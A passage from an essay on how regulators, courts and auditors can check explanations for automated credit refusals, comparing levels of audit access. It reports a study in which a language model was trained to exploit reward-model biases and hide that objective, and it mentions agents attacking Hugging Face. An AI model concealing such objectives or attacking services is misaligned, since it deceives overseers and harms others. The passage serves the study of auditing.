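The judgment had some effect beyond her case. Within two weeks, Austria's data protection authority wrote to the body that represents financial service firms about people's right to this information (Datenschutzbehörde, 2025). In the same year, Hamburg's data protection authority fined a financial company €492,000 because it had not adequately explained automated refusals of credit card applications. An authority can often recognise an inadequate explanation by reading a firm's replies, but to detect a plausible false one, it has to compare the explanation with the model.

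In its notice withdrawing its guidance, the US CFPB announced that it was reducing its enforcement to what the law strictly requires. In *CFPB Finalizes Rule Narrowing Fair Lending Regulations*, Steptoe expects states and private lawsuits to take over some of this role, and cites a 2025 settlement between Massachusetts and a student lender. The state's concerns included AI models that could harm Black, Hispanic and non-citizen applicants. Steptoe's account of the case is about unequal treatment, so it gives little evidence of how often anyone is punished for giving a false reason.

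A court can punish a false explanation only if the explanation is specific enough to be false. Whether savings were "among the principal reasons" for a complicated model's decision could depend on the attribution method and the reference data. A provider could call an expert to defend its choice, and the applicant could call another expert who preferred a different method. An agreed method would reduce this problem.

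The lawyer's reply is therefore right about what the law could do. It doesn't yet justify much trust in an individual explanation, because regulators and courts rarely compare explanations with the model. A lender has more reason to trust a provider that expects such a comparison, and the lender can create that expectation by contract.

### What inside access adds

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argued that an audit's value depends on what the auditor can see. Most outside audits of leading AI systems at the time relied on queries. The paper distinguishes four kinds of access, which would tell an auditor different things about the refused loan application:

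| Access | What the auditor has | What it could show |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Queries and outputs | Changing the applicant's age changes the decision |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as token probabilities | Age shifts the model's score even where the decision stays the same |
| White-box | Weights, activations and gradients | The model's rule or, in a large model, whether suppressing an internal pattern for age changes the output |
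| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documentation and deployment records | Which model, filter or employee produced the refusal |

White-box access lets an auditor search for failures more efficiently, since gradients show which changes to an input will affect the output most. It also lets the auditor use the interpretability methods described earlier, within their limits. But it can't show that the weights under examination are the ones used in the decision to refuse the applicant. The auditor needs deployment records to establish that, so outside-the-box access is at least as important in a dispute over one decision. If the records show that a filter rejected the application before it reached the model, the auditor doesn't need to interpret the weights.

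An auditor can inspect a model without taking a copy away. Casper and colleagues describe arrangements in which the auditor's software runs on the provider's machines, or the auditor works at a secure site under a confidentiality agreement. Like the procedure in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, these arrangements allow an inspection without making the model public.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) compared teams with different access to a language model that had been deliberately given a hidden flaw. They first trained the model on invented documents about the biases of reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. One supposed bias was a preference for recipes containing chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit many of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so. Afterwards it also exploited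 biases that the documents described but that it hadn't been trained to exploit.

Four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three had the weights and the training data, and all three found the hidden objective. The fourth had only query access and did not find it.

The experiment is useful evidence that inside access helps, but only one team worked without it, and a more skilful or luckier team might have succeeded. The successful teams used several techniques, including interpretability, tests of the model's behaviour and searches of the training data, so the experiment doesn't show how well a team would have done with the weights alone. It also concerned a general tendency of the model, so an auditor with the same access might still be unable to say why the model gave a particular answer.

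Inside access also helped in 2026, when the full reasoning traces made it much easier for Ryan Greenblatt to investigate the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents.

### Limits of the auditor

An auditor who works with the provider's permission sees what the provider agrees to show. When METR evaluated GPT-5 before its release, OpenAI gave it access to reasoning traces and answered a list of questions about how it had trained the model. METR disclosed in *Details about METR's evaluation of OpenAI GPT-5* (2025) that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report before publication. The access made the evaluation more informative than one based on queries alone, but METR had to take OpenAI's answers about training largely on trust. A provider can end the arrangement, and an auditor who wants to be invited back has a reason to avoid conflict.

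Article 58 of the GDPR lets supervisory authorities in the EU obtain all the information they need for their work, even without an invitation, from the controller and any firm that processes data on its behalf. If the applicant complained about the lender, the authority could therefore demand records from the provider too. It would still need staff who could run the model and understand the results. In CK's case, the Vienna court had to appoint an expert to work out what the company should disclose.

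An audit describes the system as it was when the auditor examined it. If a provider updates its model every week and an auditor visits once a quarter, about 12 of every 13 versions go into use unaudited. A commitment to the audited weights can reveal a later substitution. The commitment also has to cover the system prompt, filters and routing rules, because changing any of these can change the service's decisions while the weights stay the same.

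An audit after a complaint can come too late, because the provider may have replaced the model long before anyone asks to see it. More than five years passed between the first court ruling in CK's favour and the judgment of the Court of Justice. If the provider has kept neither the old model nor its records, even an auditor with full access can't establish why the model refused her.
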